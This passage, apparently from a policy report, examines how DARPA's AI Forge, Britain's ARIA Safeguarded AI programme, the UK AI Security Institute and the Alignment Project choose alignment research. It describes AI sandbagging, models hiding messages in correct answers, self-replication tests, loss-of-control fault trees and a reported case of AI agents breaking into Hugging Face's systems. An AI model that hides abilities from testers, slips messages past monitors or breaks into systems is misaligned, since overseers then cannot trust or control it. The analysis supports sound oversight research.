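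AI Forge differs from a classic DARPA programme in other ways. A governing council under DARPA and the science foundation selects the projects, and AI companies sit on an advisory board and supply computing power and access to models. DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months. Its June request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), describes university projects costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. Harpy's builders had five years and Gunning's teams four. A one-year limit favours laboratories that already work on the problem, for the reasons Myers found at the NIH, and a doctoral student could hardly begin a new line of research in that time.

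The response from universities was strong, with nearly 130 replies to the request, according to the web page for DARPA's *AI Forge*. Some people in the alignment community were also enthusiastic. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the programme a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military systems. However, interest in a funding opportunity is weak evidence that the questions are right, particularly when the funder also offers scarce computing power.

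The first competition allowed each university one proposal, on one challenge, with a budget of up to $1.5 million. In August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the programme's submission site, listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes. By December 2026, seventeen months after the White House made its request, AI Forge had produced an agenda and a competition but had yet to affect research. Projects could last up to a year, so the programme could not have had much to report by then. One of its 15 challenges is to develop credible measures of robustness, and another is to develop tests that predict how agents will behave in use. Until somebody solves those two, the council will have to judge the other 13 without a measure as dependable as word error rate.

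## Safeguarded AI: a British agency's bet on mathematical guarantees

For AI Forge, DARPA let officials and companies pick the problems and left the methods to universities. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Britain modelled on DARPA, chose the method as well. In 2024 it committed £59 million to one programme director's idea that engineers could mathematically prove an AI system would stay within agreed limits. Within about two years, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, appointed a new director and turned to cybersecurity.

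### What ministers can decide

The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* gave the UK science secretary control of ARIA's money and much of its board. The minister decides how much to grant the agency and can attach conditions. The minister also appoints the chair and the other non-executive members, except the government's chief scientific adviser, who has a seat automatically. The minister appointed the first chief executive, but the chair appoints later ones. The minister can block those appointments only on national security grounds, and can give ARIA binding orders on the same grounds. The Act also lets the agency favour research that will probably fail but could bring large benefits, and it barred ministers from dissolving ARIA for ten years.

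The *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), between ARIA and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), says the portfolio is "set by ARIA, not ministers". The Act itself does not specify who picks the programmes. The Treasury had to clear only one business case for the agency's whole first budget, which the law firm Mills & Reeve put at £800 million. The first formal review comes in 2032.

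This independence has limits. The agreement has no legal force, and a minister who disliked a programme could attach conditions to the next grant. The national security exception may matter more for AI than for most fields, because governments increasingly treat advanced AI as a security question. ARIA is also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders have few ways to find out why it started or stopped a programme.

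### One director's idea

David Dalrymple is a software engineer who helped invent the cryptocurrency Filecoin. According to ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, he has spent five years working out how mathematics could make AI trustworthy. In the thesis that launched the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) argued that very little research went into mathematical guarantees because most people thought them impossible or too slow to be useful. ARIA looks for work that is unlikely to happen without it, and this plausibly qualified. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced £59 million for the programme over four years. That was about 7 percent of the agency's first £800 million.

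Ministers therefore set ARIA's total budget, while Dalrymple chose the problem, the method and the measure of success. He wanted a demonstration in at least one area, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. He invited public comments on the thesis and, in response, put out a call earlier than planned for teams that understood the industries concerned. He also expected the theorists he funded to change problems every few months if that made sense. Few grants allow so much freedom, but the theorists still had to work within a single approach.

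### How the gatekeeper was to work

Developers mostly check AI systems by testing them. Dalrymple objected that testing cannot rule out faults, because nobody can try every input or every way of combining a model with other software. He wanted a guarantee covering every situation in a defined range, even if there were infinitely many. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which he co-wrote, lists three things this requires. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

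Suppose an AI system controls the heater in a water tank. Let *T* be the temperature now, *u* the heat the system adds over the next minute, and *d* the disturbances that nobody can predict. The world model might be:

next T = 0.9T + u + d, with d between −1 and 1

The specification is that the temperature must never exceed 50 degrees. A program called a gatekeeper can enforce this by allowing the AI's choice only if

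0.9T + u + 1 ≤ 50

At 50 degrees the AI can add up to 4 degrees of heat, and at 40 degrees it can add up to 13. If it tries to add more, the gatekeeper switches the heater off, and the next temperature is at most 0.9 × 50 + 1 = 46. A tank that starts at or below 50 degrees therefore stays there, whatever the AI proposes. This proof covers infinitely many sequences of events and doesn't require understanding how the AI makes its choices. But it does require an accurate world model. If disturbances can reach 3 degrees instead of 1, the gatekeeper could let the tank reach 52.

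Real applications have far more variables, and harm is harder to define than temperature. One of Dalrymple's sample specifications compares the AI with doing nothing:

P(someone comes to harm under the AI, but would not have if it had done nothing) < 1/10,000

AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification, which people would then inspect. Other AI models would search for the proof. A proof can be very hard to find but easy to check, so a simple program could check it, and nobody would need to trust the AI that found it. Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to address a different doubt.

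| Technical area | Doubt | Plan in 2024 | By mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can define real-world safety mathematically | A common language for world models, specifications and proofs, with software that experts can use | Expanded and renamed "Tooling" |
| Machine learning | AI with guarantees could not compete on cost | One secure institution to train models that write world models, find proofs and produce verifiable controllers | Cancelled |
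| Applications | Nobody would use it | Two to four teams working in fields such as power grids or clinical trials | Redirected, with cybersecurity first |

Dalrymple also hoped that successful demonstrations would change what companies and governments could agree on. He modelled two developers, each choosing between AI with guarantees and mainstream AI. He assumed that mainstream AI had a 50 percent chance of causing an accident that left everyone with nothing, compared with 0.6 percent for guaranteed AI. He also assumed that a developer using guaranteed AI had only a 5 percent chance of beating a mainstream rival, and that if mainstream AI won, the loser would get a tenth as much as the winner. The table gives the first developer's expected payoff, where 1 is the value of winning with mainstream AI and having no accident.

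| First developer | Rival chooses guaranteed AI | Rival chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed AI | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each developer does best by matching its rival, so both will choose guaranteed AI only if each expects the other to. But with Dalrymple's other numbers unchanged, a developer that puts the risk of an accident below about a third does better with mainstream AI even if its rival chooses guaranteed AI. Both would still be better off if both chose guaranteed AI, but someone would have to enforce an agreement to do so because each could gain by breaking it.

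### Modelling the world and defining harm

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to symbols and not to physical things. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that bugs in the software would not make it fail. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk that a Mars mission fails. He thought the most serious AI threats would be much harder to model. He argued that to predict whether a new virus would harm people, scientists would have to simulate several years of activity in a human body, which has some 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

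Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist and now its director, answered in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can leave a lot out as long as what it includes is true. The tank model, for instance, sets limits on the next temperature without predicting it exactly. For viruses, Ammann proposed checking whether any of their proteins could get them into a human cell, since a virus has to enter cells to infect someone. She accepted that this check would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

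Her proposal would miss another danger Dickson mentions, that someone could use gene editing to insert a harmful sequence directly into human cells. Ammann's general answer works best where engineers know the main causes of failure and can allow wide safety margins. In biology, a margin wide enough to cover everything scientists do not know might rule out nearly everything useful.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach had not solved the problem but "moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and he would rather researchers asked directly what could go wrong. Ammann replied that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that hers at least makes them explicit, so others can check them. She would also monitor the system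 in use and switch to a simple backup if events stopped matching the model.

One commenter on her post thought that monitoring was an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. But the monitor is meant to catch errors in the world model, which the proof doesn't protect against. The commenter does have a point about the word "guarantee", which suggests more certainty than a proof about a model can give.

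Ammann would define harm by listing the states a system must avoid in each application, instead of trying to write down all human values. She conceded that this would not work for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. An AI could also hide a message or a harmful side effect inside a correct answer. She suggested requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so that the AI could only give that answer or none. Many practical problems have several good answers, so she would also accept a limit on how much choice the AI has among them.

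The same commenter complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood settings to argue that the approach is feasible, but the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. This criticism is persuasive, because a gatekeeper could make an AI system safe to use on a power grid while millions of people used a similar system without one. How much the programme could do for alignment therefore depended heavily on the agreement Dalrymple hoped for, under which developers would use superhuman AI only with such guarantees.

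### Cancelling the machine-learning phase

ARIA had planned to give £18 million, almost a third of the budget, to a single non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work. It had already offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to prepare full proposals. In an interview that the agency published in November 2025, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained why he abandoned the plan. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, showed the same trend. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the abilities he had planned to pay for.

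Dalrymple did not at first think of stopping the competition so close to the deadline. Then he told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select no team. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" and Dalrymple quickly agreed. They called the chief executive, Ilan Gur, who said, "Great, let's do it." No minister or outside panel appears in ARIA's account of the decision.

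Dalrymple's argument was that if companies are about to develop an ability anyway, a government that pays for it gains only a little time. This applies to some of the abilities in the machine-learning phase more than others. Companies have strong reasons to make models better at finding proofs, because a computer can check the answers and developers can use the results in training. General-purpose models have since become very good at it. Companies have weaker reasons to train power-grid controllers that are simple enough to verify, or to write world models that an engineer can inspect.

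### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

In early 2026, ARIA made a second cancellation, dropping its planned call for applications in physical systems such as power grids, although existing projects could finish. ARIA explained that rapid progress had disproved "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available" (dual-use AI can do both good and harm). Dalrymple had hoped to offer gatekeepers as a safer alternative to letting the public use such systems directly, but companies released them to the public.

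Dalrymple then became an adviser and Ammann replaced him as director. In May 2026 she published a new thesis, also called *Safeguarded AI*, which confirmed that the £18 million would go to tools instead. She judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It will end in late 2027.

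Ammann wants open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs in parallel. A shared database would accept a theorem only after checking its proof. People would mainly inspect the specifications, since a correct proof of the wrong property is useless. ARIA has also invited teams to build security-critical software in eight-week cycles, while a separate team tries to break into it.

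Ammann's precedent is HACMS, a DARPA programme on secure military systems once led by Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive. Its verified components included seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). They withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including when running on a helicopter. The original proof of seL4, published in 2009, covered roughly 8,700 lines of code and took about 20 person-years. Ammann expects AI to greatly reduce the work such proofs require.

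HACMS is a good precedent for the new programme but a much weaker one for the original. Software is already written in a formal language, so a model of it can be nearly exact, and the main objections to world models apply much less to it. Hatfield-Dodds said he was broadly a fan of using AI to write verified software, but that it was no substitute for AI safety work. A commenter on Ammann's post had likewise called better software security "not really an AI safety agenda", but later added that it could be part of one. Others replied that secure computers would help laboratories contain AI systems they do not trust and protect those systems from theft.

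### A correction or a retreat

On a favourable reading, the cancellation shows why an agency might give one expert so much discretion. Dalrymple saw that his forecast was wrong and was willing to give up part of his own plan, and ARIA stopped the competition before committing £18 million. A panel running a published competition might well have chosen the best applicant and carried on. However, the same discretion had let him build a large programme around that forecast. The detailed account of the decision also comes from ARIA itself.

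On a less favourable reading, ARIA replaced a long-term alignment goal with something it could demonstrate sooner. In 2024 ARIA said the goal was "to usher in a new era for AI safety". By 2026 the goal was to have AI agents model and verify critical systems, and ARIA had moved the programme from a research area called Mathematics for Safe AI to one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. Dalrymple's original plan extended up to 15 years ahead. In the interview he favoured information technology partly because results come faster there. Ammann expects verified applications, starting with cybersecurity, to be the programme's most measurable achievement.

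There is no sign that a politician asked for any of this, and the programme's end date alone may have favoured nearer-term questions. Ammann's thesis also leaves open whether alignment methods will keep working as AI advances. How much her tools can achieve depends partly on the answer, although she had earlier defended the approach as a way to use powerful AI without having to align it first.

Still, a shorter horizon may be right. A 15-year plan won't help much if dangerous AI arrives sooner than expected, and Dalrymple had always wanted to make society harder for rogue AI to attack. ARIA also supports other alignment research by contributing to the Alignment Project.

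The two readings fit different decisions. ARIA changed its method when it cancelled the machine-learning phase, and the evidence favours seeing that as a correction, at least for proof-finding. The turn to cybersecurity may or may not have been the best use of the money, but it changed the problem ARIA was trying to solve, and the programme now has less to do with alignment.

Two kinds of evidence would help decide between these readings. If ARIA wrote down before November 2025 which advances would make the machine-learning phase unnecessary, outsiders could check whether those advances had happened, though the agency would have to release the records voluntarily. By late 2027, someone could test whether general-purpose models, using ARIA's tools, can write an inspectable model of part of a power grid and train a controller that provably keeps it stable. If they can, the cancelled work was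 redundant, but if they can't and nobody else has taken up that work, ARIA dropped research that the original goal still needed.

It would also help to know whether the researchers continued this work after the change of course. One ARIA-funded team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. The change displaced little if teams like this one find other funding and continue, but if they move to software security, it displaced the work that came closest to testing whether gatekeepers are practical in the physical world.

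How people use the new tools also matters. If AI companies adopt them to restrict what their agents can do, the programme will have kept much of its original purpose. But if people use them only to verify ordinary software, ARIA will have to show that technology companies, which already have good reasons to want secure code, would not have paid for the work themselves.

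## The UK AI Security Institute: how a government laboratory chooses what to study

ARIA cancelled £18 million of planned research, and there is no sign that it consulted a minister. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems and studies how to make them safer, is closer to politics. It is a directorate of a government department, and in February 2025 a minister changed its name and ruled out some topics in its original remit. In mid-2026 it reported more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, which is more than ARIA committed to Safeguarded AI over four years.

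### From safety to security

The institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. That November, when Britain hosted the Bletchley summit, ministers made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, 2023). Staff would test AI systems, do research that companies and universities were neglecting, and share what they learned.

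The government expected the early tests to cover whether AI could help people commit crimes or make weapons, how well safeguards worked, whether people could lose control of a system, and how AI might affect society. The effects on society included invasions of privacy, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and damage to democracy. The institute would not be a regulator, and it would not certify any system as safe or decide whether a company could release one.

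Michelle Donelan, then the science secretary, wrote in a foreword that the institute would make discussion of AI less "speculative and philosophical" and more "scientific and empirical". This politician's preference about method favours dangers that researchers can already test for. But her department also warned that testing might have fundamental limits, and it promised exploratory research alongside the tests. It committed to maintaining the institute's annual funding for the rest of the decade if the institute could show it still needed the money.

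Peter Kyle, science secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he told Parliament that the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which other parts of his department would deal with (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). He added that the new name better reflected the priorities the staff had "always focussed on". That does not match the remit in the 2023 paper, which listed bias and discrimination among the first things to test for. It may still be a fair description of what the staff had been doing.

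On the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, about two decisions he had made himself. He had told the institute to take a leading role in testing AI models wherever they came from, whether or not their developers released them openly. He had also set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. He kept loss of control in the institute's remit, citing the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks could come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

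Critics disagreed about what the change meant. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* presented it as part of a turn towards business and American policy. *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, from a research group critical of the industry, focused on the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. AI Now took the partnership as a sign that the government wanted to use advanced AI in defence, and warned that security flaws in such systems could endanger the country. Kyle had described the partnership's purpose more narrowly, as assessing whether AI could help with dangerous science.

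The change did no obvious damage to alignment research, which the institute went on to expand, but it hurt research on bias more. Kyle pointed to a grant scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge as the place for that research. But the institute could examine leading models before their release, and the scheme's grant-holders presumably could not, so moving the topic probably meant losing the chance to find discrimination before a model reached the public.

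### Three criteria and six areas of risk

*Our Research Agenda*, published after the AI Security Institute changed its name, explains how staff choose what to study. They prioritise risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced AI makes much worse, and remedies that a government-backed organisation is best placed to provide.

The criterion about remedies is, in effect, about what would happen without the institute. This is clearest for weapons, because testing whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent requires knowing which steps are hard, and much of that knowledge is secret. It is less clear for alignment, because AI companies already work on it. The argument for the institute's work on alignment is that companies neglect the parts that won't improve their next product.

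The criteria are so broad that a lot depends on the judgement of whoever applies them. They might have excluded bias even if Kyle had not. Biased decisions can do widespread harm, but simple software makes them too, so staff could have concluded that advanced AI does not make the problem particularly worse. In 2023, however, the government expected existing harms to grow as AI spread.

The agenda covers six areas of risk. For most of them, staff named the outside bodies that help them define the danger, which gives some idea of who influences the questions.

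| Area of risk | Example of the work | Who helps define the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | More than 80 automated tests, plus experts who try to draw out a model's full ability | National Cyber Security Centre and the government-backed Laboratory for AI Security Research |
| Dual-use science | Not published | Defence Science and Technology Laboratory |
| Criminal misuse | Asking models for help with crimes such as embezzlement | Home Office, police and national security agencies |
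| Autonomous systems | 50 tasks on whether a model could copy itself across the internet | AI companies and outside researchers |
| Societal resilience | Tracking how far businesses and the public come to depend on AI | Experts inside and outside government |
| Human influence | A game that tests whether a chatbot can deceive people and detect deception | None named |

Security bodies help define the danger in three of the six areas. For autonomous systems, the area closest to alignment, the institute relies on AI companies and researchers instead. That makes sense, because police and intelligence officers have long experience with criminals and spies but none with software that resists its operators.

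The autonomous systems team uses fault tree analysis, a method borrowed from the nuclear and aviation industries. Staff start with an accident, such as a model escaping human control, and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. They then list the abilities a model would need at each point, divide those into smaller abilities, and build a test for each. Research questions come from the abilities that matter to the accident but that nobody can yet measure.

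One such gap is sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability or a tendency from its testers. A model could do this by recognising that it is being tested, by waiting until after the date when testers would have finished, or by misbehaving so rarely that a short test misses it. The rare case is easy to put in numbers. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* each time it runs, and testers run it *N* times, they see the behaviour at least once with probability

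1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, testers who run it 1,000 times have just under a 10 percent chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. They would need about 30,000 runs to raise that chance to 95 percent. Yet if the public used the model ten million times a day, it would misbehave about 1,000 times a day. Ministers seem unlikely to ask for research on how often tests miss rare misbehaviour, but the answer affects how far they can rely on any of the institute's tests.

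The criminal misuse team's work is an example of research that a minister asked for. With government partners, staff wrote requests for help with crimes, reworded them many times and put them to several models. Another model then graded the replies as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. This gives each model a clear score, which companies can use to train their models to refuse more often. Staff acknowledged that the early versions tested only single written exchanges and measured whether a model complied. They planned further studies of whether a model's help made people better at crime than an internet search would.

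### What the institute wants its research to do

Staff say their research can have an effect in three ways. They inform officials in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. They turn findings into standards and protocols for other countries and companies to adopt. They also work directly with AI companies, reporting weaknesses and suggesting fixes.

All three require a user who can act on the result fairly soon, which is close to what Sarewitz and Pielke wanted from publicly funded research. A theorem that might help align systems ten years from now has no such user. But the institute has an alignment team working on mathematical questions about systems more capable than people, so staff evidently do not apply this requirement strictly.

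The institute does not publish its work on dual-use science, and says more generally that it cannot reveal the full scope of its methods and research objectives. This secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a detailed test of whether AI can help someone make a pathogen might help someone make one. But it prevents outsiders from checking some of the institute's most consequential findings. DARPA's speech tests persuaded sceptics because anyone could see how the scores were produced, and the institute cannot offer the same assurance about biological weapons. Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the budget goes to secret work.

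### Ministers, security agencies and staff

Ministers choose the budget and the broad problem. They created and renamed the institute, and Kyle also made more specific decisions when he created a team and told the institute which models to test. Security agencies supply knowledge of threats and probably influence which ones staff consider most urgent. Staff choose nearly all the methods and projects and propose many of the problems; no minister has publicly asked, for example, for a study of models that misbehave once in 10,000 runs.

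The published record leaves the boundaries between these groups unclear. Above each team's list of future research, staff write that they may extend it after consulting experts and "informed by government priorities". The same sentence introduces the lists for criminal misuse and for the mathematics of alignment, so it may be boilerplate, or it may mean that ministers can add topics to any team's list. Kyle did not say in his letter whether the institute's staff had recommended or resisted the changes. The agenda does not show how staff weigh the three criteria, how they divide money between teams, or whether a security agency can block a project or a publication.

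In mid-2026 the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director had been the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Someone in Leung's position can recommend a priority to the prime minister and then receive it back as an instruction. This makes it hard to tell whether a priority came from politicians or researchers, and it may be one reason the institute has kept so much freedom.

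### Seventeen days in autumn 2026

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the institute, defended it by arguing that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework", as quoted in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But no law requires companies to give the institute early access to their systems, so they decide whether to do so. In 2023 the leading companies had promised this access to the institute's predecessor, and the government asked them to extend it to the new body.

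In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report in the Commons with Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American agencies had examined them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The Trump administration wanted to secure American computer systems before sharing the models with allies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had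 declined to submit a model.

The administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri calculated in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the institute got its access back after 17 days, and they warned that it could no longer take such access for granted.

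Seventeen days is a short interruption for a research programme, although it can be long enough to miss the period before a model's release. The episode matters more because it showed that a foreign government can influence what a British laboratory is able to study without changing its budget, remit or staff.

The institute can study some models without anyone's permission, because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The institute reports on its website that it tested two of these models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyberattacks. They performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the ban had lasted, staff could have continued much of their research on such models, but at least in cybersecurity they would have been studying abilities that American companies' products had reached months earlier.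 They could also have tested closed models after release, when a warning is less useful.

The institute's need for companies' goodwill could also discourage it from doing research that would embarrass them. There is no public evidence that it has softened a finding for this reason, though outsiders would have trouble detecting it. Companies can also influence what an outside evaluator publishes. The MP Liam Byrne told Burnham in November that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in one evaluator's report on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

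### Where the new money went

In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, announced around £600 million for AI, most of it to defend against threats to health and security. The items listed in *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (Collins, 2026) add up to £621 million.

| Purpose | £ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 165 | 27% |
| Cyber defence | 130 | 21% |
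| AI Security Institute | 120 | 19% |
| Investment in companies, research and procurement contracts, chip design, regional support and other items | 206 | 33% |

The list has no separate item for alignment. The institute's extra £120 million is for testing new systems, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That money therefore has to cover cyber misuse, safeguards and control (research on containing untrusted AI systems) as well as alignment. Even if the institute spent half of it on alignment, that would be less than a tenth of the package and less than half of what cyber defence received.

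The biosecurity money includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect outbreaks and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. OpenAI and Anthropic will together add up to £200 million, mostly as credits for using their models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). These credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and the lab can use them only for work with the companies' own products. Still, they make a £100 million project look like a £300 million one, which probably appeals to a chancellor. The lab will be an independent non-profit, so its managers should have more protection from ministers than the institute's do.

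The package funds biosecurity and cyber defence, which are both measurable and politically prominent, as critics of government direction would expect. But it is weak evidence of distortion, because the government did not take this money from alignment research, and faster vaccines would be valuable even if no AI system helped anyone make a pathogen. The institute's share also comes to nearly two years of its existing budget. The package mostly shows that when ministers think about dangerous AI, they find it easier to fund protection against misuse than alignment research.

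### A letter to the prime minister

A month later the institute influenced the government it reports to. On 29 November 2026 its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". The letter, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), added that there was no reliable evidence the techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

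The next day, Burnham read two passages from the letter to Parliament's Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, according to the transcript Byrne (2026) posted in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. One passage described companies using AI to build their next models and the possibility that AI could eventually do this without people. In the other, the directors said they believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outrun "the ability to oversee and control them". The same day, the institute published its *Technical primer* on the subject, which explains what evidence would help governments track how much AI research is done by AI.

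Burnham then set out four principles for an international agreement, which he called the Manchester Compact and wants to conclude while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists human control first, under which AI should do what people want, and people should be able to see when it goes wrong and intervene. The other principles are openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI in the service of good ends and away from people who would misuse it. The first principle is nearly a definition of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve. G7 ministers had left loss of control out of their 2026 declaration.

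The letter was only one cause of this. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he told the committee that he had also spoken to the heads of AI companies and other leaders. The week before, a cyberattack had disrupted the work and pensions ministry, and he thought AI had assisted it. He said he had taken considerable advice before speaking, which suggests that his office knew roughly what the letter would contain before it arrived. The institute probably contributed a technical judgement that he could quote on somebody else's authority.

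Researchers who tell a prime minister that safety techniques are inadequate may also be making a case for their own budget. Weinberg made the same complaint about expert panels. That is a fair reason for caution, but the institute had already won its extra £120 million, and Bengio's international panel had reached a similar view of alignment in February.

The letter also changed the institute's own work. Burnham asked it to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offered its expertise to AI companies and other countries. The task was awkward because the institute's directors had just told him that nobody has reliable evidence that safety techniques will work on much more capable systems. Standards can still require companies to report incidents or admit independent testers, but they cannot specify a dependable way to keep such systems under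 control until researchers have found one. When Burnham's office described the funding for his plans, it mentioned testing, cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, but not research to overcome the limitations described in the letter.

### Proposals for the institute's future

Some politicians want the institute to have legal powers. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it would get them, the minister Feryal Clark answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The government gave much the same reply in October 2025, when a member of the Lords suggested binding regulatory functions (Parallel Parliament). Onwurah reopened the question after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, asking in a letter whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough (House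 of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

A legal right to examine models would protect the institute if a company refused access. It might not have ended the dispute with the White House, because British law would have required American companies to share their models while their own government asked them not to. Legal powers could also affect the research, because a company that could challenge a test in court would demand fixed, repeatable methods, and the institute's staff do some of their most useful work by letting experts improvise.

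Kyle had once told technology companies that a forthcoming AI bill would make the institute an arm's-length body, according to eWeek, but it was still part of a department in late 2026. More independence would have made it harder for a minister to rule out topics. It might also have reduced the institute's influence, since directors inside government can get a letter to the prime minister the day before he speaks to Parliament.

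Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on testing models before release. To help build a British industry of firms that check AI systems, they suggest that it maintain Inspect, its free testing software, and help set the requirements such firms must meet to win government contracts. They also propose research with ARIA on neglected problems such as identifying AI agents and tracing what they do. Both ideas would reduce the power of American companies and officials over the institute's choices. But the industrial role would give staff another aim besides understanding the most serious risks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that widening the remit would take a political decision, and that the institute must not overstretch its technical staff. They therefore advise it against becoming a research funder, though it already gives grants to outside researchers through the Alignment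 Project.

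## The Alignment Project: public money for questions written by researchers

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute opened a fund called the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on alignment. The government chose the budget and the problem, and the institute's alignment team wrote the questions. The government and the team wanted the work for different reasons. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) that "trust is one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption". The alignment team worried that no known technical safeguard would stay reliable once AI systems surpassed people. Waterman noticed similar splits between funders and investigators in the 1960s.

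### From a safety argument to a list of gaps

The team explained its method in *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, a post the UK AI Security Institute published online in May 2025. To show that an AI system is aligned, researchers need a theory of why a training method works, experiments that test the theory, and engineering that makes the method cheap enough to use. The most useful research therefore depends on what everyone else is doing, which is hard to see from inside one laboratory. The team thinks researchers respond by choosing problems that are "theoretically appealing or empirically tractable" and neglecting others that matter just as much.

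If that is right, a field can choose the wrong questions even when politicians play no part in the choice. The team offered no measurements to support its diagnosis, and it had an interest in the conclusion because it was proposing to do the coordinating. The diagnosis is still plausible, since biomedical scientists also favour projects with predictable results because reviewers do.

The team's remedy uses a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The team writes a rough version for a future AI system and splits its main claim into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough for evidence to settle. Where a claim has no evidence yet, the team restates the gap as a problem in an existing field, such as game theory, and explains what a newcomer may assume. It then looks for people in that field and pays them to work on the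 problem. The team estimates that the problems already available could occupy ten times as many theorists as now work on alignment.

In Polanyi's jigsaw comparison, helpers working in separate rooms would fail. The alignment team's approach relies on being able to divide its problem so that researchers working separately can succeed. The team says most of its questions can be understood and answered on their own.

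### Two AI systems argue

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to an idea that Geoffrey Irving and two others proposed in 2018. Irving, who co-wrote the sketch, was the institute's chief scientist and has since moved to a new organisation. Developers train AI systems partly by having people judge their answers, which stops working when people can't tell whether an answer is right. In a debate, two AI systems argue about the answer, a human judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. This should make the systems honest if exposing a lie is easier than defending one.

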